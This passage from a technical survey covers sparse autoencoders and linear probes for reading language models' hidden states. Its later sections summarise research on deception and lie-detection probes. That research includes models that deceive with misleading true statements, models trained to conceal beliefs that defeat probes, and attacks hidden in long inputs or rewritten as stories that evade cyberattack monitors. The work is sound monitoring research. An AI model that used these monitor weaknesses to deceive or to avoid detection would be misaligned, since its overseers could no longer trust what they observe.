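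### From a latent to a detector and a dataset

A latent already has the form of a detector. Its score is zⱼ, and it outputs "yes" if the score exceeds a threshold t. In an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty, the score is a weighted sum with negative values set to zero. In a TopK autoencoder, the score also depends on the other latents, because it is set to zero if K of them have larger values.

A latent's highest value over a text's tokens can again serve as the text's score, and the same method works for images. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, divided each photograph into 256 patches and used a latent's highest value over the patches as its score for the photograph.

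As with a cluster, the positives in a labelled dataset should come from the latent's whole range of activation. To test interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues drew 50 text sequences that activated a latent to varying degrees and 50 random ones that did not. If the sample contains only the strongest activations, a reader may miss a second meaning. For example, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, describe a latent that was active for texts about mathematical transforms and also for a question about the Transformers franchise, whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons. In a dataset with only the mathematical texts, this latent would have seemed to respond only to mathematics.

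Random negatives are too easy here as well, because a latent is inactive on nearly all inputs. Inputs that share a word or topic with the positives but don't activate the latent make a harder test.

### A very small autoencoder for reasoning sentences

An SAE's dictionary can be small. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) used TopK autoencoders with only 5 to 50 latents to sort the sentences that reasoning models write before they answer. The aim was to find broad operations, such as checking an intermediate result or setting a subgoal.

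They averaged the hidden states of each sentence's tokens and trained the autoencoder on those averages. The autoencoder has few latents compared with the 1,536 numbers in a hidden state of one of the smaller models, so it can't have one for every word or topic, and its latents have to capture whatever differs most between sentences. A sentence's strongest latent gives its type. A language model named each type after reading the 100 sentences with the highest values on that latent and 100 random sentences of that type, so the names reflect more than the extreme cases.

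The researchers scored each dictionary on how well a language model could sort sentences using the names of its types, how confidently the model did so, and how distinct the types were. Averaged over nine models, the scores levelled off at 10 to 20 types. For one seven-billion-parameter model, 14 of the 15 types matched a human-written label. This agreement is encouraging, but the number of types still depends on the scoring rule, as the number of clusters did in k-means.

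### Absorption and splitting

The two-latent solution for the eight texts uses both latents for c1 and c2. Now suppose that the dictionary has three latents but only one may be active per text. With only the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), c1 and c2 would have to use the legal latent alone, and the total squared error would be about 2.0. Pointing the third latent in the direction that c1 and c2 share, about (0.89, 0.46), can reduce the error to 0.03. The table shows the values for both solutions, with the constants left out of the second for simplicity.

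| Text | Two latents: legal | Two latents: negation | Three latents: legal | Three latents: negation | Three latents: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| n2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| a1 | 1.9 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| a2 | 1.7 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| b1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| b2 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| c1 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.28 |
| c2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 2.10 |

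With t = 0.5, the negation latent detects b1 and b2 but misses c1 and c2, and its AUROC for negation drops from 1.0 to 0.69. Researchers call this absorption, where a general latent fails to activate on some cases it should cover because a more specific latent activates instead. Splitting occurs when several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace a broad latent from a smaller one. In the example, "legal" has split into "legal without a negation" and "legal with a negation".

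Absorption is easy to overlook. Every text that strongly activates the negation latent contains a negation, so a reader who looks at these texts will confidently name the latent "negation". The missed cases appear only when someone collects negated texts without using the latent and finds that half of them score zero on it.

Both a strict limit of one latent per text and a penalty on the sum of the values can favour the "both" latent. If we allowed one latent per text on average, as BatchTopK does, the two-latent solution would fit, since it uses eight active values for eight texts. The penalty would still favour the "both" latent because it describes c1 with a value of 2.28, while separate latents for "legal" and "negation" need 2.0 + 1.1 = 3.1.

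Peng and colleagues observed the same thing in a real model. They trained dictionaries of nine sizes on gemini-embedding-2, a Google model that represents a whole text as one list of numbers. In the dictionary with 512 latents, one latent responded to inputs with the prefix "a", including 96% of those with "ab", 88% with "ap" and 99% with "as". In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent responded to only 24%, 34% and 39%. Three new latents, one for each longer prefix, responded to most of these inputs instead. The direction of the "ab" latent combined "ab" with some "a", so it could represent an "ab" input without the general latent.

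In even larger dictionaries, the general latent became more accurate again. The dip also disappeared when the smaller dictionaries were allowed 128 active latents per input, like the largest, instead of 32. This suggests that much of the splitting came from too strict a limit on active latents, as in the eight texts. One can check for this by training a second dictionary with a looser limit and seeing whether the general latent now activates on the cases it missed.

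### Planted features

The true features of real hidden states are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues tested dictionaries on artificial states built from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each state a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They then trained four types of autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, and measured how close the nearest latent came to each original direction.

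In the first version, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance in the states but found almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them.

In the second version, the feature frequencies were very uneven, as they tend to be in real data. The most common features appeared in about 6% of states and the rarest in about three in a million. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

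A rough calculation shows how these figures can be consistent. With such uneven frequencies, the most common 8% of the features account for about 55% of all activity in the data, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct the data well by learning the common features and approximating the rest with whatever directions it has. Learning a feature that appears three times in a million states would barely improve the reconstruction, but someone searching for unnamed distinctions may be looking for a feature that rare.

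TopK does not solve the problem in general. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, ran a similar test with 768 numbers per state, 60 active features and equal frequencies. With 3,072 planted features, both TopK and the plain autoencoder with a penalty recovered the directions almost perfectly. With 9,216 features, the average cosine between planted and learned directions was 0.78 for the plain autoencoder and 0.23 for TopK. Which design recovers features best, and whether any of them works at all, depends on how many features there are and how common they are, which nobody knows for a real model. Both tests also planted features that occur independently, which is presumably easier than the real case.

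### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also used real states to test whether the usual scores distinguish good dictionaries from poor ones. They trained ordinary autoencoders and three other kinds in which some part stayed at or near its random starting values. If the scores measure how well an autoencoder has learned the model's features, those three kinds should score much worse than the ordinary ones.

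The headline results are close. In a test of interpretability, a language model described each latent and another had to predict from the description which texts activated it. The restricted version had an accuracy of 0.87 and the trained version 0.90. In sparse probing, which uses labels to pick the single latent that best separates a concept's positives from its negatives and then measures the accuracy of a classifier on it, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. (A test of editing the model's knowledge through latents gave a similar picture.)

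However, the headline figures come from different restricted versions, and none of these matched the trained autoencoder in every case. The table gives the results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 160 active latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Version | What stays random | Variance explained | Sparse probing (guessing = 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Each direction keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 |
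| Frozen decoder | The latents' directions | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Frozen encoder | The weights that decide when a latent is active | 0.48 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction, which is about thirty times the typical value for two random directions in 2,304 dimensions. The encoder is also trained in both decoder versions. Because the encoder determines when a latent is active, it could produce sensible detectors even if the decoder's directions were meaningless.

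The frozen encoder is therefore the most relevant comparison. Its detectors are random weighted sums with learned thresholds. They did clearly worse on interpretability, with only about 30% scoring above 0.7, but in sparse probing they still achieved more than half of the trained autoencoder's advantage over guessing. This is probably because, with 73,728 random detectors to choose from, some will happen to correlate with almost any concept.

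Across two models and several layers, trained dictionaries were significantly better than the random baseline in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and in all 30 on reconstruction. But a dictionary's scores on these tests mean little without that baseline. A probing accuracy of 0.72 is weaker evidence that the dictionary contains the concept when random weights reach 0.64.

Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Heap and others, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, as evidence that SAEs find features even in untrained networks. An untrained transformer still gives every word its own random list of numbers, so a latent that responds to one word would be easy to describe. Such a latent reflects the text rather than anything the network has learned. To test whether a feature comes from training, a researcher could run the same search on an untrained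 copy of the network and see whether the feature appears there too.

### Disagreement between seeds

Training starts from random values set by a number called the seed. Venhoff and colleagues report that Paulo and Belrose found that large autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds shared only about 30% of their latents. They repeated the test on one of their own small dictionaries, with 15 latents and five seeds. On average, 93% of the latents matched one in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.7. So a dictionary of 15 broad types is fairly reproducible, but a given latent in a dictionary of tens of thousands may well be missing from the next run.

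Choi and colleagues attribute part of this to the encoder, which has to estimate all the strengths in a single step, using one weighted sum per latent. Its estimates are often poor. In their planted-feature test with 3,072 features, the plain autoencoder's directions were almost perfect, but its values had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true strengths. When they kept the directions and searched for the best values separately for each state, the correlation rose to 0.98 and the explained variance rose from 66% to 89%.

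Their method, ConSDL, drops the encoder and runs this search on each batch of states throughout training, an approach known as sparse coding.

1. Hold the directions fixed and find the non-negative values that minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty on their sum. This takes many small steps, each of which improves the reconstruction a little and then moves all values towards zero.
2. Keep the latents that are active and recompute their values without the penalty, to undo the shrinkage.
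3. Hold the values fixed and adjust the directions to improve the reconstruction, with an extra penalty if two latents that are active together point in nearly the same direction.

ConSDL recovered nearly all the planted features in all 16 settings, including those with large dictionaries and uneven frequencies. On real states from four small vision and language models, the matched directions of two runs had an average cosine of 0.84, which is 18% higher than the average of six kinds of SAE but only 2% higher than the best of them. The agreement between the latents' values was 36% higher than the average and 13% higher than the best.

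This is good evidence that a better search for the values makes dictionaries more reproducible, but weaker evidence that the latents are the model's real features. In the planted-feature tests, dictionaries that agreed across seeds also tended to recover the correct features, but a method can be consistently wrong. Principal component analysis, for example, gives the same directions every time because it has no random start. In sparse probing, ConSDL did about as well as the better SAEs. It also takes more compute to train, and Choi and colleagues have not yet tried it on models with billions of parameters.

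Features can also still split as a dictionary grows. In an image model, a small ConSDL dictionary had one latent for golden retrievers, and a dictionary four times as large had six related ones for things like fur, tails and puppies. Plain and TopK autoencoders kept a single retriever latent at both sizes. The finer latents may be useful, but they also show that reproducibility alone doesn't determine how fine a dictionary's features should be.

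### The atomic-feature theory

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about large dictionaries. They assume that every state is exactly a sum of at most K features from a fixed set, the "atoms", and that the atoms' directions are distinct enough to recover their strengths. If the data also contain enough different combinations of atoms, they prove that the set is unique in this sense: no other dictionary can describe all states with fewer than K active latents, and any smaller dictionary needs at least 2K for some state.

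Real dictionaries are too small to contain all the atoms. Under the theory's second result, the recovery principle, such a dictionary still learns the most common atoms if the limit on active latents is right and no two features always occur together. A dictionary with m latents recovers an atom if the atom's frequency exceeds some constant multiple of the combined frequency of all atoms outside the m most common. As m grows, that combined frequency falls, and the dictionary recovers rarer atoms without losing the common ones.

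In tests on two embedding models, about 70% of the latents in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 latents. Dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal components shared at most 15%, so similar data alone doesn't explain the overlap.

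This can be consistent with the low agreement between seeds. A small dictionary contains mostly common features, and Peng and colleagues found that common features were the most likely to persist. Most latents in a large dictionary are rarer, and autoencoders also failed to recover the rarer features in the planted-feature tests. A latent that recurs across sizes, seeds and datasets is a better candidate than one that appears only once.

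The 70% supports the claim that many directions are stable, but it doesn't prove that atoms exist. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so partners can still differ substantially. The theory also assumes that each feature has one fixed direction, but there is good evidence that some features don't.

### Features with more than one dimension

Language models appear to represent the days of the week as a cycle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, collected hidden states from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B for texts that differed only in the day, the year, the colour or a similar quantity. The states for each quantity lay along a smooth curve or surface, which the researchers call a manifold, with similar values close together.

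To see why this is a problem for an SAE, imagine a network that represents the time of day as a point on a circle. A latent's value can't be negative, so two directions can't reach the whole circle, but three evenly spaced ones can, which would be a compact description. The autoencoder could instead use twelve latents, each covering about two hours. This takes up more of the dictionary but needs fewer active latents per state, so training that rewards sparsity may produce this solution.

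With twelve latents, a researcher would find one for "around two in the afternoon" and another for "around four", and might never notice that they belong to the same circle. The latents could also be centred on the odd hours instead of the even ones with much the same loss, so two seeds could easily give different latents. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that some of the disagreement between seeds arises this way, in which case both dictionaries correctly describe the same circle.

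In Llama-3.1-8B, they found a messy mixture of the two solutions, which they call dilution. When they added latents one at a time to reconstruct each manifold, the reconstruction kept improving well past the manifold's number of dimensions. For calendar years, some latents tracked the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others tracked the decade. Most of the five kinds of autoencoder they trained showed this pattern.

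One remedy is to group the latents afterwards. Latents that describe the same manifold don't necessarily point in similar directions, and grouping them by direction worked poorly. The researchers got better results by grouping latents according to whether they were active together more or less often than their overall frequencies would predict. This recovered groups for temperature and colour, and found a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They describe the approach as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things at once make these patterns harder to detect.

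Block-sparse methods build the groups in from the start. Fel and colleagues divide the latents into blocks of a few directions each. For every state, the method keeps the k blocks with the greatest length,

‖z_g‖ = √(z_g1² + z_g2² + … + z_gb²),

and sets all the other blocks to zero. Within an active block, the values can be anything, including negative numbers. For the time of day, one block with two directions would be enough. Its length would indicate whether the text mentions a time, and the angle between its two values would indicate which time. The length gives a yes-or-no detector, and the angle gives a finer label that a single latent can't provide.

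The three versions of the method differ in how they choose the active blocks and whether the directions in a block must be at right angles. The researchers tested all three on artificial states made from known circles, spheres and other shapes. A single block explained 93 to 97% of the variance of its shape, compared with about 53% for a TopK autoencoder. The mixture of factor analyzers also failed in its published form, probably because it assigns each state to one region, while these states were sums of several shapes.

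This test favours the method because the artificial data exactly matched the method's assumption. Researchers still have to choose the block size for a real network. In the image model DINOv3, the method found manifolds for shadows and lighting, and most features had two to four dimensions. Blocks of a few directions therefore seem a reasonable starting point for images.

### A list of candidates

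Despite these criticisms, an SAE produces a long list of candidates with little compute, and nobody has to think of a concept beforehand. One graphics processor can produce 73,728 latents in twelve hours, or about 0.6 seconds per latent, and each latent has a score for every input. A candidate can be useful without being the one true feature, as long as it holds up on held-out data.

Beattie and colleagues used the list in this way. They wanted to know which visual traits distinguish pairs of butterfly subspecies that mimic each other. They ranked all the latents of an image model by

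selectivity = 2 × |AUROC − 0.5|,

where the AUROC measures how well the latent separates the two subspecies. A selectivity of 1 means perfect separation in either direction. The top-ranked latents repeatedly matched traits that biologists already use to tell the subspecies apart, although the researchers had supplied only the subspecies labels. (Whether this works better than a probe is a separate question, which depends on whether the concept is already known.)

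The same paper shows why the list is not a complete inventory of what the model represents. The researchers looked for latents that matched the object classes in a labelled collection of photographs, such as "person" and "toilet". A plain SAE had a reasonably good latent, with an average precision of at least 0.3, for 26% of the classes, well above principal components (8%) and k-means (3%). A Matryoshka autoencoder reached 41%, which still left most of these everyday classes without such a latent.

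A missing latent is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent something. The feature may be too rare, a more specific latent may have absorbed part of it, or it may be spread over a dozen latents that look unrelated. For the same reason, we can't treat the number of latents as the number of features. When a promising latent misses some known positives, the first step is to check which other latents are active on them. In the eight texts, checking either c1 or c2 would reveal the "both" latent, and a detector that flags a text when either this latent or the original one exceeds 0.5 catches all four negations with no false positives.

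## Evidence from labels: probing

Even the best sparse autoencoder in the photograph test had no good latent for most of the everyday object classes. But a researcher who already has photographs labelled "toilet" can fit a detector, called a probe, directly to the labels instead of searching a dictionary for a matching latent. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) traces the method to Alain and Bengio, who trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of two image-recognition networks.

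Probing reverses the order of the previous two methods. Researchers start with a description and labelled inputs, then train a detector. A probe therefore has a name before anyone has seen what it responds to, and much of the research on probes is about whether that name is accurate.

### Two ways to fit a probe

Most probes are linear. They score a state with a weighted sum plus a constant, s(h) = w·h + b, and differ in how they choose the weights w. The simplest choice is the difference of means,

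w = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ is the average state of the examples labelled "yes" and μ⁻ is the average state of those labelled "no". It takes no training, and the point halfway between the two means gives a simple threshold.

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability,

p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(h))),

and searches for the weights and constant that minimise

−Σ [y log p(h) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(h))] + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

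where y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A positive example adds 0.11 to the sum if its probability is 0.9 and 2.3 if it is 0.1, so confident mistakes are expensive. The last term keeps the weights small. A state has thousands of numbers and many training sets have only a few hundred examples, so countless sets of weights would fit the labels perfectly, and the penalty decides between them.

In the eight texts, those with a negation have a mean of (1.0, 1.05) and those without have a mean of (0.975, 0.05). The difference is (0.025, 1.0), so the probe's score depends almost entirely on the second number. The first number nearly cancels out because each group contains two legal texts. With the threshold set halfway, at 0.57, the probe classifies every text correctly. The lowest score among the texts with a negation is 0.95, and the highest among the others is 0.15.

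Real hidden states contain a few numbers with very large values, which can dominate a difference of means. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, therefore standardises each number before fitting, subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Which method detects better seems to depend on the model. According to Bajwa and Poesio, Marks and Tegmark found that the difference of means did worse than logistic regression at classifying true and false statements in Llama-2-7B, but about as well in the 13B and 70B versions.

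### Layer, tokens and pooling

The researcher also has to choose a layer and the tokens to read. Researchers often try many layers and keep the one that scores best on held-out data from the same source, but this can hide differences that matter later.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Such probes can also be used for error mining. They scored the probes by the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much the remaining answers improve as the ones the probe is least certain about are discarded. It is 1 for the best possible order and 0 for a random one. On held-out data similar to the training data, probes on a middle layer scored 0.58 and probes on the last layer 0.52. When the training data came from a different task, the scores fell to 0.25 for the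 middle layer and −0.05 for the last.

The choice of tokens showed the same pattern. On familiar data, averaging the states over the model's whole answer gave 0.58, and reading only the answer's last token gave 0.57. After training on a different task, the scores were 0.25 and 0.09, respectively.

A probe can also learn which tokens to count. An attention probe gives token j the weight

aⱼ = e^(q·hⱼ) / Σₖ e^(q·hₖ),

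where q is a vector that it learns together with w, and then adds up the weighted token scores. It helps to leave out tokens that can't carry any information about the label. In one of Bajwa and Poesio's training sets, 53% of the tokens were formatting markers that were identical for both classes and only diluted the average.

### Where the labels come from

Human labels with the same name can follow different standards. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, combined nine collections of texts by language learners, all labeled on the European proficiency scale from A1 to C2. In two collections, the label is the rounded average of three raters' scores. In another, the levels are based on rankings from 37 people who compared texts in pairs. In a fourth, the label comes from the course the learner attended. Because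 of these differences, a text labeled B1 in one collection may not count as B1 in another.

Contrasting prompts are an easier way to get labels. To train a deception probe, Bajwa and Poesio gave the model the same true fact twice, once after telling it to be an honest assistant and once after telling it to be a deceptive one. They cut off the last five words of the fact so that the model could still complete it truthfully or falsely. The probe used only the tokens of the fact, because the word "deceptive" in the instruction would have given the label away. This helps, but attention can still carry information about the instruction into those tokens. The labels also show only which instruction the model received, so researchers have to infer the model's intention from them.

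When a language model does the labelling, the probe can learn patterns specific to that model's judgments. Stacey and colleagues compared two sets of labels meant to mark correct answers, one from a language-model judge and one from AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether an answer agrees with a reference. On long answers graded by AlignScore, a probe trained on AlignScore labels scored 0.39, while a probe trained on the judge's labels scored −0.08, no better than guessing.

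Finally, the label can come from the behaviour of the model under study. In the lie-detection experiment of *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply counts as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. This definition excludes honest mistakes, but it also excludes deception by true statements. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested three open-source models and found that some reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false.

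### A confounded training set

Correct labels are not enough either. Suppose a researcher trains the negation probe on only four of the eight texts (n1, n2, c1 and c2). The means are then (1.95, 1.0) and (0.05, 0.05), so their difference is (1.9, 0.95) and the halfway threshold is 2.40.

| Text | In the training set? | Negation? | Score | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | yes | no | 0.19 | no |
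| n2 | yes | no | 0.10 | no |
| c1 | yes | yes | 4.85 | yes |
| c2 | yes | yes | 4.47 | yes |
| a1 | no | no | 3.90 | yes |
| a2 | no | no | 3.42 | yes |
| b1 | no | yes | 0.95 | no |
| b2 | no | yes | 1.33 | no |

The probe is right on all four training texts and wrong on all the others, because it has learned to detect "legal" instead of negation. Both training texts with a negation are legal, and both without one are not. "Legal" is a confound, a property that occurs together with the intended one in the data, so a probe can learn it instead. More texts of the same two kinds would not reveal the problem, even as a held-out test set, because they would share the confound.

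Logistic regression finds almost the same direction from these four texts. It helps to add training texts that have only one of the two properties. If we add a1 and b1, logistic regression with a weak penalty puts nearly all its weight on the second number and classifies all eight texts correctly. The difference of means only improves to (0.6, 0.93), and it still gets a1 and b1 wrong although they are now in its training set. Two of the three training texts with a negation are legal, compared with one of the three without. The difference of means picks up every such imbalance, so it needs more balanced data than logistic regression does.

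### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed even if the network hasn't computed the property. If the hidden state identifies the current word and the probe has enough parameters, the probe can memorise a label for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this memorisation. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags, from the hidden states of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition.

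Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to represent these random tags, so a probe can do well on them only by memorising which word got which tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
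| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network is 0.1 points more accurate but can memorise far more, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that this may be because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word.

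This explanation also suggests a weakness in the control task. Each word's random tag depends on the word's identity, which the hidden states contain, so accuracy on the control task reflects the states as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a method that replaces the separate classifier with a prompt. The method reached 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real ones. Judged by selectivity, it would have been the worst of the probes compared, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite.

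A probe could be highly selective even if it has learned a confound. One that has learned "legal" instead of "negation", for example, detects a real property of the states and doesn't need to memorise anything. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the states encode the target property, which goes too far when there is a confound. A control task helps with a confound only if its labels are designed around it.

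*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will recover the answer. Copying works more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well using only the position. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from the position. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks the link between labels and individual states. Probes trained on the real labels had a higher AUROC than those trained on shuffled labels in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B. This is good evidence that the probes use information other than position.

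### Truth probes and negated statements

Truth probes are the best-known case of a suspected confound. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers on a language model's hidden states to predict whether a statement is true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested such probes on new kinds of statements and found that they failed to generalise in very basic ways, particularly to statements with a negation.

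For example, suppose the training set contains only affirmative statements, such as "Paris is in France" (true) and "Paris is in Italy" (false). A probe could learn to detect whether the two places belong together, which predicts the labels perfectly. But it would also score "Paris is not in France" as true and "Paris is not in Italy" as false, and so get every negated statement wrong. An AUROC well below 0.5 on a new kind of statement therefore suggests that the probe detects a real property whose relation to truth is reversed for those statements.

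These failures are one reason researchers now judge probes on data from a different source. Bajwa and Poesio, for example, cite them as a reason to base their conclusions on tests outside the training distribution. They also removed a confound from the training data for their probe for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false claims. In 29% of the negative examples, the model agrees because the user is right, so a probe that had learned only to detect agreement would get these wrong.

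Recent probes still have this problem. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on 8,916 responses from three language models that were playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. When they don't, a probe can presumably use the character as a clue. The researchers call for training data in which truth isn't correlated with other concepts, the same remedy as adding a1 and b1 in the eight texts.

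Instructions to lie may be another such clue. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested two kinds of probe and two other lie detectors on 31 models with two billion to a trillion parameters. When prompts induced the models to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. But both probes were much less accurate on 13 models trained to conceal a belief. Only a language model that read the written reasoning remained accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, and Cooney attributes part of this result to having used the same reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs.

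### New tasks and new collections of text

Stacey and colleagues measured how quickly probes fail as the training data becomes less like the test data. They used four question datasets and two summarisation datasets, and kept the training set at 1,800 examples. The table shows the scores of a small neural network that reads a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training data | Short answers | Long answers |
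|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Several other datasets, from the same and other tasks | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset from the same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets from other tasks | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset from another task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

For short answers there is a simple alternative that needs no labels, the probability that the model itself assigned to its answer. It scored 0.57, so the probe was better on familiar data and clearly worse everywhere else. For long answers the alternative was useless, at −0.01. (Part of the drop depends on how one grades the answers. With a language-model judge, the short-answer score after training on several other tasks was 0.48 instead of 0.35.)

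The hidden states still contain information about correctness in every task, because linear probes trained and tested on the same dataset perform well. The direction of that information seems to change between tasks. A probe that predicts errors on trivia questions may therefore detect "probably wrong about trivia" well, but "uncertainty" is too broad a name for it. The researchers also built a detector that relies more on the answer's probability the further a hidden state is from the training states. For short answers, it scored 0.66 on familiar data and at least 0.57 on other data, but it didn't work for long answers.

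Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan found a similar drop for language proficiency. They trained five kinds of probe on seven embedding models, using 6,049 texts in seven languages. They measured agreement with the labels using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalizes large misses more than small ones. The average agreement was 0.59 when the test texts came from the same nine collections as the training texts, and 0.38 when they came from a collection left out of training.

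A baseline that used only essay length and average sentence and word length scored 0.45 and 0.34. The probes' advantage over it fell from 0.14 to 0.04, so most of the information about proficiency that they had seemed to capture beyond text length did not carry over.

In these collections, a probe can use a text's language as a shortcut to estimating its level. In the Italian collection, 775 of the 806 texts are at level A2 or B1, while in one of the English collections, 487 of the 488 are at B1 or above. Larger models and more flexible probes didn't solve the problem, as one would expect if the fault lies in the training data.

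### From short prompts to very long ones

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in user prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training prompts were short, but Gemini also accepts inputs of around a million tokens, so the researchers hid harmful requests before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code.

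Averaging over tokens is a bad idea here because it hides a short request in a long text. If a 200-token request scores 5 per token and ordinary code scores −1 per token, the average over 900,000 tokens is −0.999. Taking the maximum instead brings back the problem that a long text has more chances of one high score by accident. The results show both effects.

| Detector | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long ordinary inputs |
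|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Same weights, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention within windows of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe that missed 99% of long attacks failed because of its pooling; its direction was usable, as the second row shows. Training on long inputs fixed the attention probe but took 22 times the resources. Computing the attention within short windows worked nearly as well with short training prompts, but still missed 26% of the attacks that unfolded over several turns and 42% of those that another model had rewritten as stories.

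Setting the threshold was a separate difficulty because almost all real traffic is harmless. The researchers therefore weighted a false alarm on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They also found that sending the least certain 8% of prompts to a language model gave fewer errors than either detector alone, although the error bars are wide.

### A new model instead of new data

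Developers replace their models often, and a probe trained on one model might not work on the next. Tsatsos tested this with four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. He trained a probe for harmful requests on each base model and applied it, unchanged, to two successors. One was the chat version, and the other was distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on text that DeepSeek-R1 wrote.

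The training set, XSTest, has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe and "How can I kill a person?" is unsafe. The base probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 on types of prompt that were not in their training data. The AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.010 on the distilled models, and by between −0.006 and +0.027 on the chat models.

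The probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation between the classes, even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. To see whether such a rotation is unusual, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Distillation rotated them by similar amounts. If rotation were the only change, a probe at 30 degrees to the new direction would still keep cos 30° = 87% of the separation. The probes may have kept more than this because some of the movement was at right angles to their weights and so didn't affect the scores.

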